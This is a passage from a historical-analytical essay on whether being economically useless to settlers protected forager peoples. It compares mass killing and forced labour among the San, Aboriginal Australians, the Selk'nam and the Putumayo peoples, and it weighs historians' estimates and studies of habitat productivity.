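In the 1770s, San resistance stopped the colony's advance and forced farmers to abandon some outlying farms. The farmers responded with much larger campaigns. In 1774 a force of 250 men, known as the General Commando, killed 503 San and captured 239, while only one settler died. Commando leaders twice asked for permission to take no prisoners, and the Company refused. But on 5 June 1777, after more raids, its Council of Policy at the Cape approved the killing of San wherever commandos met them. The council still asked commandos to avoid cruelty towards prisoners, women and children, a request that Adhikari regards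 as little more than habit. He thinks the decision mainly gave official approval to what commandos were already doing.

In 1792 the council softened its policy and offered a reward for each San person official commandos captured alive. It hoped to reduce the killing, but some frontiersmen began hunting San for the money.

Adhikari estimates that commandos killed 8,000 to 10,000 San between 1770 and 1800 and captured another 2,000 to 3,000. The deaths equal roughly a third of the San population of 1652. Nobody knows how many more San died of hunger or thirst after losing their springs.

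### From extermination to assimilation

Britain occupied the Cape in 1795 and took permanent control in 1806. British officials wanted to end the frontier war by turning the San into herders and farm workers. In 1798 the governor, George Macartney, asked farmers to give the San livestock and barred colonists from Bushmanland, the dry country south of the Orange River. The government also encouraged missionaries and looked for San chiefs it could deal with.

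Some humanitarians, including the missionary John Philip, called for the San to become British colonial subjects, believing this would protect them (McDonald 2022, *Debating San provenance and disappearance*).

Commandos killed far fewer people under the British. The surviving figures, all incomplete, also show that the commandos' aims changed.

| Commandos | San killed | San captured | Killed per captive |
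|---|---|---|---|
| General Commando, 1774 | 503 | 239 | 2.1 |
| Graaff-Reinet district, last decade of Dutch rule | 2,504 | 669 | 3.7 |
| Graaff-Reinet district, 1813–1824 | 97 | 280 | 0.3 |

By the 1810s, commandos in Graaff-Reinet seemed more interested in capturing San people as workers than in killing them. Captives were usually forced to work, and farmers commonly traded San children.

The rest of the British plan failed. Hungry people ate most of the sheep they received, all eight missions founded for the San closed, and farmers ignored the boundary of Bushmanland. Adhikari notes that the San were too few and too unimportant to the economy to get much government attention. In this case their economic irrelevance made things worse, because officials had little reason to spend money protecting them.

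Independent San bands survived longest in Bushmanland, where farmers saw little to gain except hunting and occasional grazing. That changed in the 1850s, when merino sheep proved able to live there, boreholes provided water, and a nearby copper boom created a market for meat. Farmers moved in and massacred San bands. Louis Anthing, a magistrate who investigated the killings from 1861, collected evidence that a few large expeditions had killed several hundred people. He estimated that no more than 500 San were left in Bushmanland. He asked for a reserve and a separate magistracy to protect them, but the Cape government would not pay for either.

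San people still live in South Africa. Estimates from the 2000s suggest that about 7,500 people there identified as San, though some 6,000 of them had come from Namibia and Angola around 1990. Other South Africans descend from captives whom colonists classed as "Hottentots" and later as "coloured".

Commandos almost certainly killed more Cape San than the anthropologist Miklós Szalay estimates. He rejects the view that colonists exterminated the San, arguing that commandos mainly wanted workers, spared most women and children, and killed no more than 3,000 to 4,000 people in all. Adhikari replies that the first two rows of the table already add up to 3,007 deaths. Those rows leave out most other districts and years, and all killings by unofficial commandos. Szalay's account of forced absorption fits the early nineteenth century better than the 1770s.

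Other historians accept that colonists killed San on a large scale but disagree about what to call it. Nigel Penn once described the killing to Adhikari as a "partial genocide", because commandos generally killed the men but took many women, and especially children, prisoner. He has also written of genocidal policies without that qualification. Lawson (2016), in *Collection of chapters at the cutting edge of genocide studies*, thinks Adhikari draws too sharp a line between Dutch and British rule. He argues that the British continued to destroy San society, although less intensely, so both periods could belong to a single genocidal process.

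### Tasmania

British colonists arrived in Tasmania, which they called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803. According to Relli (2025), in *Colonialism in Tasmania, Australia (What You Should Know)*, historians estimate that 6,000 to 8,000 Aboriginal people lived there at the time, though nobody can know the exact number.

The colonists arrived in 1803, and for the first 14 years conflict was muted and local. Large-scale sheep farming took off in 1817, and settlers quickly occupied the grazing land. The historian Lyndall Ryan calculates that more than 80 per cent of the Aboriginal population had gone by 1832. The sudden demand for pasture explains the timing of this collapse much better than the colonists' presence alone.

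The fighting that followed became known as the Black War, which Ryan's *'The long shadow of remembrance'* dates from 1823 to 1834. The historian Nicholas Clements estimates that colonists killed more than 600 of the 1,000 Aboriginal people in the war zone, according to the University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014). The war zone covered only part of the island, so this death rate can't be applied to the whole population of 1803.

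The colony's governor, George Arthur, and the government in London both tried to restrain the settlers, fearing that the extinction of Aboriginal Tasmanians would leave an "indelible stain" on the British Empire. But neither was prepared to give up the sheep country. In 1830 Arthur organised the Black Line, in which more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers formed a cordon and swept across the settled districts, but they caught very few Aboriginal people.

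Arthur then turned to negotiation and reached a verbal agreement with Mannalargenna, an important Aboriginal leader, under which Aboriginal people would leave Tasmania for a sanctuary in Bass Strait. The government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. Arthur probably wanted to save lives, but the removal also gave the settlers the land they had been fighting for.

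Older histories often described Aboriginal Tasmanians as extinct. In fact their descendants live in Tasmania today and form part of Australian public life.

Historians have argued bitterly about the Black War. Ryan and Henry Reynolds describe it as a guerrilla war for possession of the island. Keith Windschuttle challenged such accounts in 2002, and Ryan writes that people still dispute whether massacres were the war's defining feature and how many people died in them.

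In Victoria, the Aboriginal population fell by more than 80 per cent between 1835 and 1851. Ryan questions why many historians call the destruction in Tasmania genocide but blame disease for the decline in Victoria, even though settlers seized land and carried out massacres in both places.

### Tierra del Fuego and Queensland

The Selk'nam, a foraging people, lived on the main island of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. They probably numbered 3,000 to 4,000 when gold miners and sheep ranchers arrived in the 1880s. As ranches took over the open north of the island, hungry Selk'nam killed sheep. Large livestock companies then paid hunters for each Selk'nam they killed, and asked for a pair of hands or ears as proof.

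Chile moved most of the Selk'nam in its territory to a mission on Dawson Island, and epidemics killed many people in the missions. In 1899 Esteban Lucas Bridges, who lived among the Selk'nam, counted about 783 survivors, roughly two thirds of them in missions. Martin Gusinde, a priest and ethnologist, put the number of survivors at 279 in 1919. Killing, disease and deportation happened during the same period, so it is hard to say how many deaths each caused.

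We know more about the ranchers' purpose. Mauricio Braun, one of the largest landowners, admitted that he had paid for some of the campaigns and said he was only protecting his investments. A judicial inquiry found a few farm workers at fault, but they went free within months, and the owners never faced prosecution.

In Queensland, the colonial government paid for much of the killing. Its Native Police consisted of Aboriginal troopers under white officers, and their sole purpose, according to Queensland State Archives' *Queensland Frontier Wars*, was to violently eliminate Indigenous resistance to settlement. Lumholtz often heard colonists argue that Aboriginal people were unwilling to work "and hence they are not fit to live". These colonists thought Aboriginal people's lack of value as workers justified killing them.

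Historians disagree sharply about the number of deaths. In *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, Evans and Ørsted–Jensen (2014) estimated Native Police killings from the number of camps, how long each one operated, how often patrols went out and surviving reports of clashes. They added killings by settlers to get a total of about 65,180 Aboriginal deaths between the 1820s and the early 1900s, as Triple A's *Raymond Evans* reports. About 1,500 people died on the other side. An earlier estimate by Ørsted-Jensen, given in Honest History's *Webpage of resources related to his book Frontier History Revisited*, was well over 30,000 Aboriginal deaths.

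Mark Finnane and Jonathan Richards accept that colonists killed large numbers of Aboriginal people but consider the recent high estimates unreliable. According to Harry Gentle Resource Centre's *Speculating about genocide*, they find errors in the counting and argue that the surviving records are not a fair sample. This is a serious problem for a method that multiplies deaths per patrol by the number of patrols, because the total will be too high if the patrols that left records were deadlier than most.

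Adhikari estimates that more than 250,000 Aboriginal people lived in Queensland before colonisation and that their population fell by over 90 per cent, a loss of at least 225,000 people. Even 65,180 violent deaths would account for less than 30 per cent of that loss. As in California, disease, hunger and falling birth rates probably caused most of the decline, although the killing was deliberate and government forces did much of it.

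### The Griqua: race or resources?

The Griqua show that foragers could face extermination from people who were not European. The Griqua, a mainly Khoikhoi-speaking people of mixed origins, lived along the Orange River, north of the Cape Colony. In the 1810s and 1820s they moved from subsistence herding to commercial stock farming, using markets that British rule had opened. *Regimes and Rights on the Orange River* (Cavanagh, 2012) describes how Philippolis, a Griqua state founded in 1826, dominated its neighbours, including the San.

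Griqua commandos killed San bands across the region between the 1820s and the 1850s. In 1830 a Griqua man named Willem Barend reportedly justified the policy by saying that San children grew up to steal cattle and that "the women breed them". An old history republished by Victoria Institutions quotes Jan Pienaar's later evidence in a land dispute: "We exterminated the Bushmen, and Dr. Philip gave us the country." Dr. Philip was a missionary who had campaigned to protect the San.

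Adhikari concludes that competition for resources was central to these conflicts, and that racism mainly made the killing easier to carry out and justify. The Griqua are good evidence for this. They killed San for much the same reasons as the trekboers and defended the killing in much the same terms, so white supremacy, at least, can't have been necessary for extermination.

But the comparison does not show that markets were decisive. The Griqua obtained guns and horses through the same trade that made their cattle more valuable, so we can't tell how much of the violence came from the profits and how much from the weapons. They were also outside the control of colonial officials, and the historian Robert Ross thinks this is why they treated the San more brutally than trekboers under British rule did.

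The Cape is a problem for the theory that markets drove the killing. In his comparative work, Adhikari identifies international demand for livestock products as the main driver of such conflicts. Yet he describes the eighteenth-century trekboers as farming mainly to support themselves, and attributes their expansion chiefly to population growth. They still tried to exterminate the San. This suggests that any society that keeps needing more land can be dangerous to the people living there, even if it doesn't produce for distant markets, although strong demand makes the process faster.

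In other cases racism seems to have mattered more than economic interest. Settlers in German South West Africa, now Namibia, were desperately short of workers after the colonial wars of 1904 to 1908, but Robert Gordon argues that the colonial regime still pursued genocidal policies against the San. The Germans had already destroyed most of the Herero, who were herders rather than foragers. In *Destroying to Replace*, a review of a later book by Adhikari, Harris (2023) writes that economic motives mattered less there than in California or Queensland, though competition for grazing and German ideas of racial superiority both fed the conflict. So racism could sustain a campaign even when the colony would have gained more by keeping people alive.

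### How resistance made people into targets

Foragers who had no economic value to settlers could come to have a negative value if they raided. In the displacement condition, this means that W, the value to the newcomer of having the holders stay, falls below zero. On these frontiers, the settlers' own herds often drove foragers to raid, so the settlers helped cause the fall in W.

In the invented near-desert case, the land is worth 15 to the farmers and the costs of taking it add up to 25, so the band keeps it. If cattle from nearby farms then drive off the game and the band begins raids that cost the farmers 15, W drops from 0 to −15. Resistance also makes the band harder to remove, which might raise C from 20 to 22. The right-hand side is now 22 − 15 + 5, or 12, which is less than the land's value of 15, so the farmers gain by driving the band out. The value of the land and the farmers'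 need for the band's labour have not changed.

The timing at the Cape and in Tasmania fits this explanation. The Dutch Company refused to approve extermination until San raids had halted the colony's expansion, and Arthur ordered the Black Line after years of Aboriginal attacks. In both places, officials urged restraint until resistance threatened the settlers' livelihoods.

Settlers left most of the written records, however, and they had good reason to present their attacks as responses to raids. Some settlers provoked the conflict, as Hall boasted of doing in California. At the Cape, farmers formed unofficial commandos to seize land or capture workers, and official commandos attacked peaceful camps even when their instructions forbade it. The records may therefore exaggerate how often resistance came first.

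Keeping the peace did not make foragers safe either. Penn argues that the uneasy peace under British rule left San bands vulnerable in a new way, because settlers often caught them off guard. A hungry band that raided cattle could expect a commando in response. If it left the cattle alone, it still had to find food, and farmers who wanted its land might attack it anyway.

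## Whether useful labour protected a people

If being economically useless to a stronger society protected a group, groups whose labour that society wanted should have fared worse. Some colonies allow a rough test, because the same settlers met one people they valued as workers and another they did not. The people they valued were usually more likely to survive, but they seldom kept their land or freedom, and in some places the demand for their labour led to their deaths.

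### Land or labour

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonists who want labour from colonists who want land. Colonists who run mines or plantations with local workers need the local people, however badly they treat them. Settlers who want the land for themselves and bring their own workers would gain if the local people disappeared. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) called settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". Elimination in his sense ranges from massacre to policies that absorb a people into settler society.

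Wolfe sees being superfluous as a weakness, because people whom settlers don't employ can't even threaten to stop working, as workers can. His argument is nearly the opposite of the claim that irrelevance protects weak groups.

Davies (2023), in *The World Turned Outside In*, objects that Wolfe and his followers took a model from Australian history, where it already fit poorly, and applied it to much of the world. He complains that the settler will to eliminate now seems to exist outside history, so scholars find their own premises wherever they look. This is a serious problem when asking whether labour saved lives, because the difference between massacre and assimilation is most of what we want to explain. If both count as elimination, the theory fits almost any outcome.

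### Khoikhoi and San at the Cape

Farmers at the Cape took land from both the Khoikhoi and the San, but they wanted the Khoikhoi as herdsmen, often on pastures where the Khoikhoi had once grazed their own herds. Many Khoikhoi became something close to serfs. From 1809 British law required them to have a fixed address and to carry a pass when they travelled, which in practice tied most of them to a farmer. The government lifted these restrictions in 1828.

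The Khoikhoi also died in large numbers, many of them from smallpox in 1713. Hitchcock and Babchuk, in *Genocide of Khoekhoe and San Peoples of Southern Africa*, put the population of the whole region in 1652 at about 600,000 Khoikhoi and 300,000 San. They write that tens of thousands of Khoikhoi and San were killed or died of mistreatment and disease early in colonisation. Nobody has figures good enough to compare the two death rates within the Cape Colony. The clearest difference is that the colony approved the extermination of the San but never that of the Khoikhoi.

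The two peoples differed in more than their labour. The Khoikhoi had cattle to trade and chiefs who could make agreements on behalf of many people. Once they had lost their herds, they had few ways to live except by working for farmers, whereas a San band could still hunt and gather if it could find enough land. So the farmers may have spared the Khoikhoi partly because the Khoikhoi were easier to control than the San.

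Farmers did come to want the labour of San children. The historian Jared McDonald's chapter in *Genocide on Settler Frontiers* (2014), edited by Adhikari, covers the trade in these children between about 1806 and 1830. As San resistance weakened and the farms grew, farmers captured more children to meet their need for workers. They called training the children "taming". According to Adhikari, attackers on many frontiers spared children because they were young enough to train.

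British officials made rules about the employment of Khoikhoi and the treatment of slaves, but few about the San. Farmers took advantage of this by passing off San children as "Hottentots", the colonial name for Khoikhoi, which gave them tighter control over the children. According to McDonald, the result was to destroy the culture of the San who had survived the killing. There is no reliable count of the children taken.

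Children were more likely to survive a raid because farmers valued them as workers. The demand for their labour also gave farmers a reason to raid camps, including those that had taken no cattle.

### Damara and San in German South West Africa

German South West Africa is a harder test, because its settlers hunted the San even though they were short of workers. The German army had largely caused that shortage. In 1904 General Lothar von Trotha had ordered the annihilation of the Herero, even though the settlers could have used their labour. Some Germans objected that the war was destroying the supply of cheap labour, but by then much of it was already gone.

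Mines and farms boomed after the war, and the settler population nearly doubled, from 7,110 in 1907 to 13,962 in 1911. *Hiding in Full View* (Gordon 2009) recounts that employers recruited in South Africa and considered bringing in workers from China and India. From 1908 police and soldiers also rounded up San people and handed them over to farmers and mines. A 1912 census of the Grootfontein district, where settlement was growing fastest, counted 2,829 San, of whom 997 (35 per cent) already worked for settlers.

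In October 1911, after San had killed a few settlers and African migrant workers, Governor Theodor Seitz ordered patrols to use firearms "in the slightest case of insubordination" and against suspects who ran away. Gordon calls the order a warrant for genocide because officials knew that San people usually fled when they saw a patrol. In the same order, Seitz told officials to try to keep the San at work and to send strong prisoners to the diamond fields. The governor reported more than 400 patrols in 1911–12. Of 32 San prisoners listed in one survey at the port of Swakopmund, 15 died within a year.

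Settlers wanted workers they could keep. They could often get Herero and Nama people to work by letting them own a few animals, although the law restricted this. Settlers believed that the San wanted neither livestock nor money, and a San worker who disliked a farm could go back to the bush. The colony's chief medical officer wrote that the San had little economic value but great scientific value, and proposed a reserve for them, citing a law that protected gorillas in Cameroon.

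The labour shortage even gave settlers a reason to attack the San. Owambo men from the north were the colony's most important new source of labour, and their number rose from about 4,000 in 1908 to 11,764 in 1914. To reach the mines they had to cross San country, where San sometimes attacked them. The mines valued these workers more than the San, and the chamber of mines asked the government to clear the area.

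The Damara lived in the same colony, and Adhikari also classes them as hunter-gatherers. German writers called them "born servants", and the Germans adopted no policy of exterminating them. Before colonisation, neighbours of the San and the Damara had held almost the opposite view, valuing the San as guides and hunters and regarding the Damara as marauders who deserved to be wiped out. So whether a people counted as useful depended a good deal on who was judging them.

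The Damara's reputation as workers did not keep them safe during the war. Ramsay (2018) estimates in *Kalahari Holocaust* that about 17,000 Damara, at least a third of the population, died between 1904 and 1907. Their paramount leader, Cornelius Goresub, had urged them to stay neutral, and the clans mostly agreed. Some joined the Herero anyway, and others had to fight when German troops attacked their communities.

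The San death toll is even less certain. In allAfrica's *Namibia's Forgotten Genocide*, Gordon says that nobody knows how many died, but that official estimates of the San population fell from between 8,000 and 12,000 in 1913 to 3,600 in 1923, which would be a loss of 55 to 70 per cent. However, Cultural Survival, which urges caution about the figures, reports that a 1970 census counted 21,900 San. Growth from 3,600 to that number would have required about 3.9 per cent a year for 47 years, which is very unlikely for poor farm workers with little medical care. The 1923 estimate probably left out many people or covered a smaller area. The figures suggest a severe loss, but we can't subtract the 1923 estimate from the 1913 one to get a death toll, or compare the result with the Damara's loss of a third.

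The organised hunting ended in 1915, when South Africa conquered the colony and announced that it would prosecute anyone who shot San people. In 1916 a court sentenced a farmer named Karl Becker to life in prison for killing six San, two of them children, whom he had caught eating his ox. The new rulers had no higher opinion of the San than the Germans did, and they had fewer police. Gordon thinks they may have held back mainly for fear of embarrassment at the League of Nations, because South Africa had justified taking the territory by pointing to German brutality. The League was founded only in 1920, so this fear cannot explain the ban itself, but it may explain why the restraint lasted.

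Nothing suggests that San labour suddenly became more valuable in 1915, so the change is easier to explain by N, the penalty that settlers expected, than by W, the value of having the San stay. Some violence also continued unrecorded. *“Taming” Bushman farm labour* argues that farmers used more of it as the administration shrank, to turn the San into tied workers.

### Sheep stations, pearling boats and rubber

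Settlers in Western Australia could not easily do without Aboriginal workers. According to Australian Book Review, the colony had only 5,000 Europeans in 1850, 21 years after it began. Gold rushes later brought more people and eased the labour shortage in the south-west, but the new sheep and cattle stations in the north were also short of workers.

The north-west's two main industries, pastoralism and pearling, both needed a great deal of labour. *A disguised and unquestionable form of slavery* describes how pastoralists treated the Aboriginal people on their leases as "wandering retainers", whom they could bind by contract and put to work. Many of these pastoralists also bought shares in pearling boats, so some employed Aboriginal people both on land and at sea.

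The historian Ann Curthoys, whose work Adhikari summarises, found that station work and pearling had very different effects. Station owners took the land, forced people to work and often mistreated them, but some communities survived with parts of their culture intact. Pearling brought "brutality and death", separated people from their country and their families, and helped to destroy some groups. She judges that the treatment of pearling workers, but not of station workers, came close to genocide. She also questions the view that Australian settlers were interested only in land.

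The need for labour was not enough to protect people, since pearling and station work both relied on them but pearling was less safe. A likely reason is that a station owner needed people who knew the country and would still be there the next year, and it suited him to have their families live nearby. The master of a pearling boat could look for more divers further along the coast.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a worker produces goods worth 10 a year if his employer feeds him properly. If the employer drives him harder, he produces 25 a year but dies after two years. Working him to death brings in 50, as much as five years of decent treatment, so an employer who expects to leave within five years makes more that way. If the employer can capture a replacement every two years at a cost of 10, he earns an average of 20 a year for as long as the supply lasts, twice what decent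 treatment would earn him. Keeping workers alive is more profitable in the long run only if a replacement costs more than 30.

During the rubber boom in the Putumayo, a region of the Amazon that Peru and Colombia both claimed, Indigenous people were treated with extreme brutality even though their labour was useful. In the early twentieth century a company owned largely by the Peruvian trader Julio César Arana, and registered in London from 1907, forced Huitoto, Bora and other Indigenous people to collect wild rubber. Its station managers earned commission on the rubber. Overseers flogged people who brought too little, and starved or shot others. Managers had little reason to think about the long-term labour supply, and armed parties could hunt down people who ran away.

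Roger Casement, a British consul who investigated in 1910, concluded that at least 30,000 people had died in about twelve years so that the company could obtain 4,000 tons of rubber. That is one death for every 133 kilograms. The estimate is rough because Casement spent only about two months at the rubber stations, nobody had taken a census, and disease killed many people in the same period.

The Putumayo is strong evidence that irrelevance can protect people. The rubber was worthless to the company without people to collect it, so if their labour had been useless, the company would have had little reason to enter their forest. The displacement condition does not predict this kind of harm because it is about who keeps the land, and the company wanted the collectors to stay where they were.

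### Sharing the land at Ghanzi

The main exception to the pattern of violence between stock farmers and foragers is the Ghanzi district of the Bechuanaland Protectorate, now western Botswana. White settlers, mostly Boers (Dutch-speaking farmers from South Africa), arrived there in the 1890s and took land that officials had declared empty, though San people lived on it. Yet the anthropologist Mathias Guenther found that relations were largely peaceful, and sometimes friendly.

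Silberbauer (1974), in *Social change Among Bushmen of the Eastern Ghanzi Ridge*, describes about 30 early ranches of some 86 square kilometres each. The first party of settlers had to leave their wives and children in the care of local San for more than a year. The San were the only workers available. They herded cattle, ploughed, harvested and taught the ranchers about the country, and in return received rations, year-round well water and some protection from other peoples. San bands continued to hunt and gather, and adjusted their territorial boundaries to match those of the farms. Guenther adds that many Boers lived in San-style huts, had San nannies for their children and spoke San languages.

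This was patronage, not equality. The San had lost the legal right to their land, though Silberbauer writes that they took many years to realise it. Not all the settlers were kind. Ramsay (2018), in *Ghanzi In History (Part 7)*, quotes a 1920 petition in which they complained of "useless wild Bushmen" who would not work, and asked the government to give the land to former soldiers. They also hinted that they might take the law into their own hands over stolen cattle. The same community asked the government to remove other Africans from the district but let the San stay as farm workers.

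Researchers suggest several reasons why Ghanzi stayed peaceful. Labour was certainly one, but it can't be the whole explanation. Silberbauer notes that far more San lived on each ranch than it needed as workers. Some were workers' relatives, but a rancher short of grass or water would still have had good reason to send most of them away.

The land was probably easier to share because it was dry. Settlers were few, and the land between their farms was unfenced and still had game and wild plants, so a San band could give a farmer room without losing everything it lived on. The first 37 claim holders arrived in 1898, but many moved on, and by 1910 only 11 farms were occupied (Ramsay 2018, *Ghanzi In History (Part 6)*).

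Adhikari thinks the small market mattered most. The Ghanzi Boers were so isolated that they farmed mainly to feed themselves and had little to gain from clearing the land of its inhabitants. The protectorate's British resident commissioner complained that there was no market for their cattle and that the government was feeding 90 per cent of the Europeans in the district. But the trekboers had also farmed largely for themselves, and they had not kept the peace. Some Ghanzi settlers did well from cattle trading in the 1920s and 1930s, and no campaign of killing followed. A small market may have helped keep the peace, but it does not guarantee it.

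Guenther also credits missionaries and the League of Nations with restraining the settlers, though the League can't have influenced the first two decades of settlement. At the time of the 1920 petition, Ghanzi had one white police officer, in charge of a small African detachment, and the nearest magistrate was far away in Maun. Official attitudes may have mattered more than the number of officials. Mmegi, a Botswana newspaper, reports that the authorities in Ghanzi eventually took a "live and let live" approach to San who lived independently, while those across the border in South West Africa used harsher methods.

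The arrangement broke down when ranching modernised. In the late 1950s and early 1960s the government enlarged the ranching area and sold about 150 surveyed ranches as freehold. Owners could now borrow against their land, and some 50 new families arrived who felt no obligation to the San. Fences replaced herders, and engine pumps replaced the people who had wound water up from the wells. Ranchers bought more expensive cattle and brought in Bantu-speaking workers to handle them. More cattle ate more of the wild plants, while the new fences and hunters with modern rifles wiped out most of the antelope.

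Silberbauer puts San unemployment at about 75 per cent in 1964. Ranchers began to move unemployed people off their land, and communities of 40 to 80 people shrank to a few households, or even one. The San could no longer live by hunting and gathering, so losing their jobs left them without a living. Drunkenness and violence became common.

Highland landlords stopped wanting their kelp workers when the price of kelp fell, and farmers in Namibia later stopped employing many San for similar reasons. In 1970, 15,121 of the 21,900 San in the census, or 69 per cent, lived on white-owned farms. After independence in 1990, according to Gordon, a minimum wage made it uneconomical for farmers to keep many of them. Some farmers switched to game farming, and others sold to black farmers who preferred to hire their own relatives. Many San ended up in overcrowded communal areas or in informal settlements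 near towns.

### How much difference labour made

In these cases, neither useful nor useless peoples were consistently safe. The cases also differ in many ways besides the settlers' need for labour.

| People and period | Need for their labour | Market for the goods produced | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape San, 1770s | Low | Limited | Mass killing |
| Khoikhoi at the Cape, 1700s | High | Limited | Near-serfdom, heavy losses from disease |
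| San in German South West Africa, 1911–15 | High, but settlers distrusted them | Strong | Mass killing and forced labour |
| San at Ghanzi, before about 1950 | High | Very small | Patronage |
| San at Ghanzi, 1960s | Low | Improving | Unemployment and eviction |
| Aboriginal station workers in Western Australia | High | Strong | Forced labour, some communities survived |
| Indigenous peoples of the Putumayo | High | Very strong | Mass death through forced labour |

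The two pairs from southern Africa are the best evidence that being wanted as workers helped people to survive, because both peoples in each pair lived under the same colonial rulers. The Khoikhoi and the Damara suffered terribly, but neither faced a general policy of extermination on the grounds that they were useless. A comparison of Western Australia with Tasmania and Victoria supports the same conclusion, since settlers in Tasmania and Victoria had less need of Aboriginal labour and Aboriginal societies there soon collapsed.

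None of these cases shows that being valuable as workers made a people free. Employers who badly needed workers tended to use passes, contracts, kidnapping and violence to stop them leaving. People were in a stronger position if they could feed themselves without working for employers, as the San at Ghanzi could while wild food remained. But the same kind of independence could also be dangerous, because it made the San in German South West Africa look worthless to employers.

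Seven cases are far too few to separate the effect of labour from that of other conditions. The explanations proposed for Ghanzi include at least four conditions: a need for workers, dry land, a small market and outside oversight. Even if each is either present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways, and only a few of these have known historical examples. The conditions also tend to occur together, because dry and remote places often have small markets and few settlers, and therefore a shortage of workers. Ghanzi might have stayed peaceful because of any one of these conditions, or only because all of them were present together.

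## Poor land and remoteness as protection

Dry land may have helped keep the peace at Ghanzi, where ranchers had little reason to want every acre. Irrelevance is most likely to protect people in places like this, where others value a group's land as little as its labour. In the displacement condition, L is then so low that even a small cost of taking the land exceeds it.

If poor land protects people, the foragers who survived long enough for anthropologists to describe them should mostly have lived on land that farmers did not want. Many anthropologists assumed that farmers had seized the good land and left foragers with deserts, tundra and deep forest, an idea called the marginal habitat hypothesis.

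### Do foragers live on poorer land than farmers?

Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe tested the idea in *How marginal are forager habitats?* (2007). They judged land by its net primary productivity, the carbon its plants take in each year minus what they use to stay alive. NASA estimates this from satellite data, in grams of carbon per square metre per year. Porter and Marlowe compared 186 pre-industrial societies that anthropologists had selected to represent the world's cultures. Of these, 36 foraged and 150 farmed or herded.

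*Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?* (Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues, 2019) reports that Porter and Marlowe rejected the hypothesis that foragers live on poorer land. The productivity of foragers' land averaged 600 grams, compared with 737 for everyone else's, but the difference was not statistically significant. A blog post, *living on edge* (2006), quotes Porter and Marlowe's explanation that even this difference came mainly from foragers in the far north, where it is too cold to farm. In warm climates, foragers had slightly more productive land than farmers.

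But the test could easily have missed a real difference, because there were only 36 forager societies and their land varied widely. If the published ranges are standard deviations, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the productivity of foragers' land runs from about 300 grams below that of the other societies' land to about 25 grams above it. Foragers are therefore unlikely to have had much better land than farmers and herders, but their land could have been 40 per cent less productive.

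Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15 years of satellite data instead of five. They looked at the average and the best land within 15 kilometres and within 120 kilometres of each society, and allowed for rainfall, latitude and reliance on fishing. Foragers' land again did not differ significantly in productivity from farmers' land, and herders had the poorest land. The !Kung, a San people of the Kalahari who feature in many textbooks, had unusually poor land for foragers. Their best land was only about a third as productive as the model predicted for foragers at that latitude.

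In a later study, *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023) found the opposite. In their much larger sample of 1,188 societies, foragers' land was significantly less productive. They counted a society as foragers if it depended on farming for less than 16 per cent of its living, while the earlier studies had used 10 per cent. With the new cut-off, they also found a significant difference in the smaller sample, so the larger number of societies cannot be the whole explanation, and the choice of which societies count as foragers seems to matter a good deal.

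None of these studies can include foragers who disappeared before anyone described them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the sample has few societies from the valleys of the Nile, the Ganges, the Yangtze and the Mississippi, where foragers must once have lived but other people took over long ago. The sample also records each society at only one date, so it is weak evidence of whether foragers could stay where they were living. The Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, for example, appear as they were in 1865, about two decades before sheep ranchers arrived and began destroying the neighbouring Selk'nam.

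### Why lush land can be useless for crops

Plant growth is also a poor measure of what land is worth to a farmer. A rainforest produces a lot of plant matter, but most of it is inedible leaves and wood or hard-to-reach food high in the canopy. Clearing the trees does not solve the problem, because heavy rain washes nutrients out of the soil and waterlogs seedlings. Weeds, insects, rodents and wild pigs thrive in the same conditions. When the Indonesian government moved people from the country's crowded inner islands to the rainforests of the outer ones, their farms failed for these reasons.

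Disease can make good pasture useless too. In much of Africa, tsetse flies carry infections that harm cattle, depriving farmers of meat and animals to pull a plough. People who live beside the Mbuti, foragers of the central African rainforest, grow crops and keep goats and chickens but cannot keep cattle.

Medupe and colleagues found that intensive farming, growing crops on permanent fields with little or no fallow, became more common as rainfall rose from very low levels, then much rarer as it rose further. Above a certain level of rainfall, they found only four societies that farmed this way, including the Inca and the Sherpa. All four lived in highlands, where water runs off the slopes and cold limits pests and competing plants.

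Dry land with a river can be better for crops than it looks from a satellite. The Pokomo of Kenya, for example, irrigate fields in near-desert along the Tana River. Medupe and colleagues found that foragers and intensive farmers had about equally productive land on average, and they think the farmers' main advantage was water that did not depend on local rain.

Farming can also support far more people than foraging on equally productive land. Where even the best land produced no more than 1,000 grams, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a foraging society had about a 75 per cent chance of having fewer than one person per square mile (2.6 square kilometres). For intensive farmers, that chance never rose above 25 per cent. So a territory that feeds only a few forager families may still be very attractive to farmers, particularly if it has water. Foragers would be safest on land that fed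 them well but was unsuitable for their neighbours' crops.

### The Rhine–Meuse wetlands

Ancient DNA suggests that foragers in the Rhine–Meuse region had something like this protection. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) analyses the genomes of 112 people who lived between 8500 and 1700 BCE in what is now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. In most of Europe, farmers of western Anatolian descent had mixed with local foragers by about 4000 BCE and replaced 70 to 100 per cent of the foragers' ancestry. In the Rhine–Meuse region, people continued to have about half forager ancestry for some 3,000 years longer than in most of the continent.

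Farmers reached the southern part of the region around 5500 BCE and settled on loess, a fertile wind-blown soil. The land to the north had rivers, peat bogs, dunes and a delta full of fish, fowl and game. The people there had taken up some farming by about 4200 BCE but still lived mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing.

The earliest of these part-time farmers, from between 4400 and 3800 BCE, varied widely in ancestry. A mother and daughter had only forager ancestors, while others had between 37 and 84 per cent forager ancestry. For about the next 1,500 years, forager ancestry was usually 40 to 50 per cent.

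The farmer ancestry came mostly through women. Y chromosomes pass from father to son, and all 43 men from this period with suitable data carried types common among earlier foragers. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, and 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages came from farmers. The most likely explanation is that forager communities took in farming women, who probably brought knowledge of crops and animals.

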